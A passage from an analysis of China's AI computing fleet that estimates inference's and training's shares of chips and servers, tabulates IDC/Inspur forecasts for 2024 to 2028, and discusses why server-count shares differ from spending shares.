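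But business use is growing quickly. More than 200 companies now use over 1 trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine, double the number at the end of 2025. OpenAI reported about 200 such customers in 2025, and Corvino used that number to estimate American demand. Chinese demand may therefore already exceed the assumed 40% of the American level, although American use has presumably grown since then too.

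Corvino also projected the fleet to the end of 2026, assuming two, five or ten times as much inference and the same amount of training. Training's share of assigned chips would fall from 23% to 13%, 6% or 3%, respectively. But processing more tokens doesn't always require more chips. A company that cut its computing per token by 80%, the same percentage Zhipu reports saving on its costs, could process five times as many tokens on the same machines. Corvino kept training constant only because it was unclear whether it would rise or fall, and ByteDance's plans suggest that it will rise.

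### Inference's share in market surveys

Chinese articles about AI infrastructure often cite a forecast that inference will reach 73% by 2028. It comes from an annual report that IDC publishes with Inspur, a maker of AI servers. The 2025 edition, *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告*, gives both the forecast split and the size of the market, which it measures in sales of AI servers:

| Year | Inference | Training | AI server market ($ billion) | Training, if the shares are of money ($ billion) |
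|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 65% | 35% | 19.0 | 7 |
| 2025 | 67% | 33% | 25.9 | 9 |
| 2026 | 70% | 31% | 33.7 | 10 |
| 2027 | 72% | 28% | 43.4 | 12 |
| 2028 | 73% | 27% | 55.2 | 15 |

The shares for 2026 add up to 101%, probably because of rounding. IDC calls them the workloads of AI servers, but doesn't say whether it measures the servers' number or their value. But in the late 2023 edition, IDC refers to the share of servers with training workloads, which was 49.4% in the first half of 2023. So the 73% is probably a share of servers, and almost certainly not of computing time or tokens.

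Inference's share of servers can be larger than its share of spending because training servers can cost much more. If a country buys 100 AI servers, 73 for inference at 1 million yuan each and 27 for training at 3 million each, inference accounts for 73% of the servers but only 47% of the spending. The prices are invented, but a server with eight H200s does cost several times as much as one with weaker chips.

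IDC's categories also cover much more than frontier models. A bank's fraud detector and a factory's inspection cameras need AI servers, and IDC counts training either of them as training. IDC expects companies that stop developing their own models to have spare capacity, which they could use for inference without buying anything new.

The shares can change quickly from year to year. IDC expected training to take 58.7% of servers in 2023 as a whole, up from 49.4% in the first half, because so many Chinese companies were building their first large models. It also forecast that inference would reach 72.6% by 2027. The later edition gives 72% for the same year, so IDC's long-term forecast barely changed after DeepSeek's success.

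The market grew much faster than IDC expected. In February 2025, IDC forecast 1,037 exaflops of AI computing in China for that year, but the official figure for the end of the year was 1,590. Its figure of $33.7 billion for AI servers in 2026 is about a quarter of Rhodium's figure of $139 billion for AI infrastructure, although Rhodium also counts buildings and other equipment. IDC's split therefore describes a much smaller market than the real one, and the extra machines may not have been divided between training and inference in the same proportions. Inspur also has an interest in reports that predict strong demand for servers, though it gains from that demand whether the servers are used for training or inference.

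If IDC's percentages are shares of spending, annual spending on training servers more than doubles between 2024 and 2028, from about $7 billion to $15 billion, even though training's share drops from 35% to 27%.
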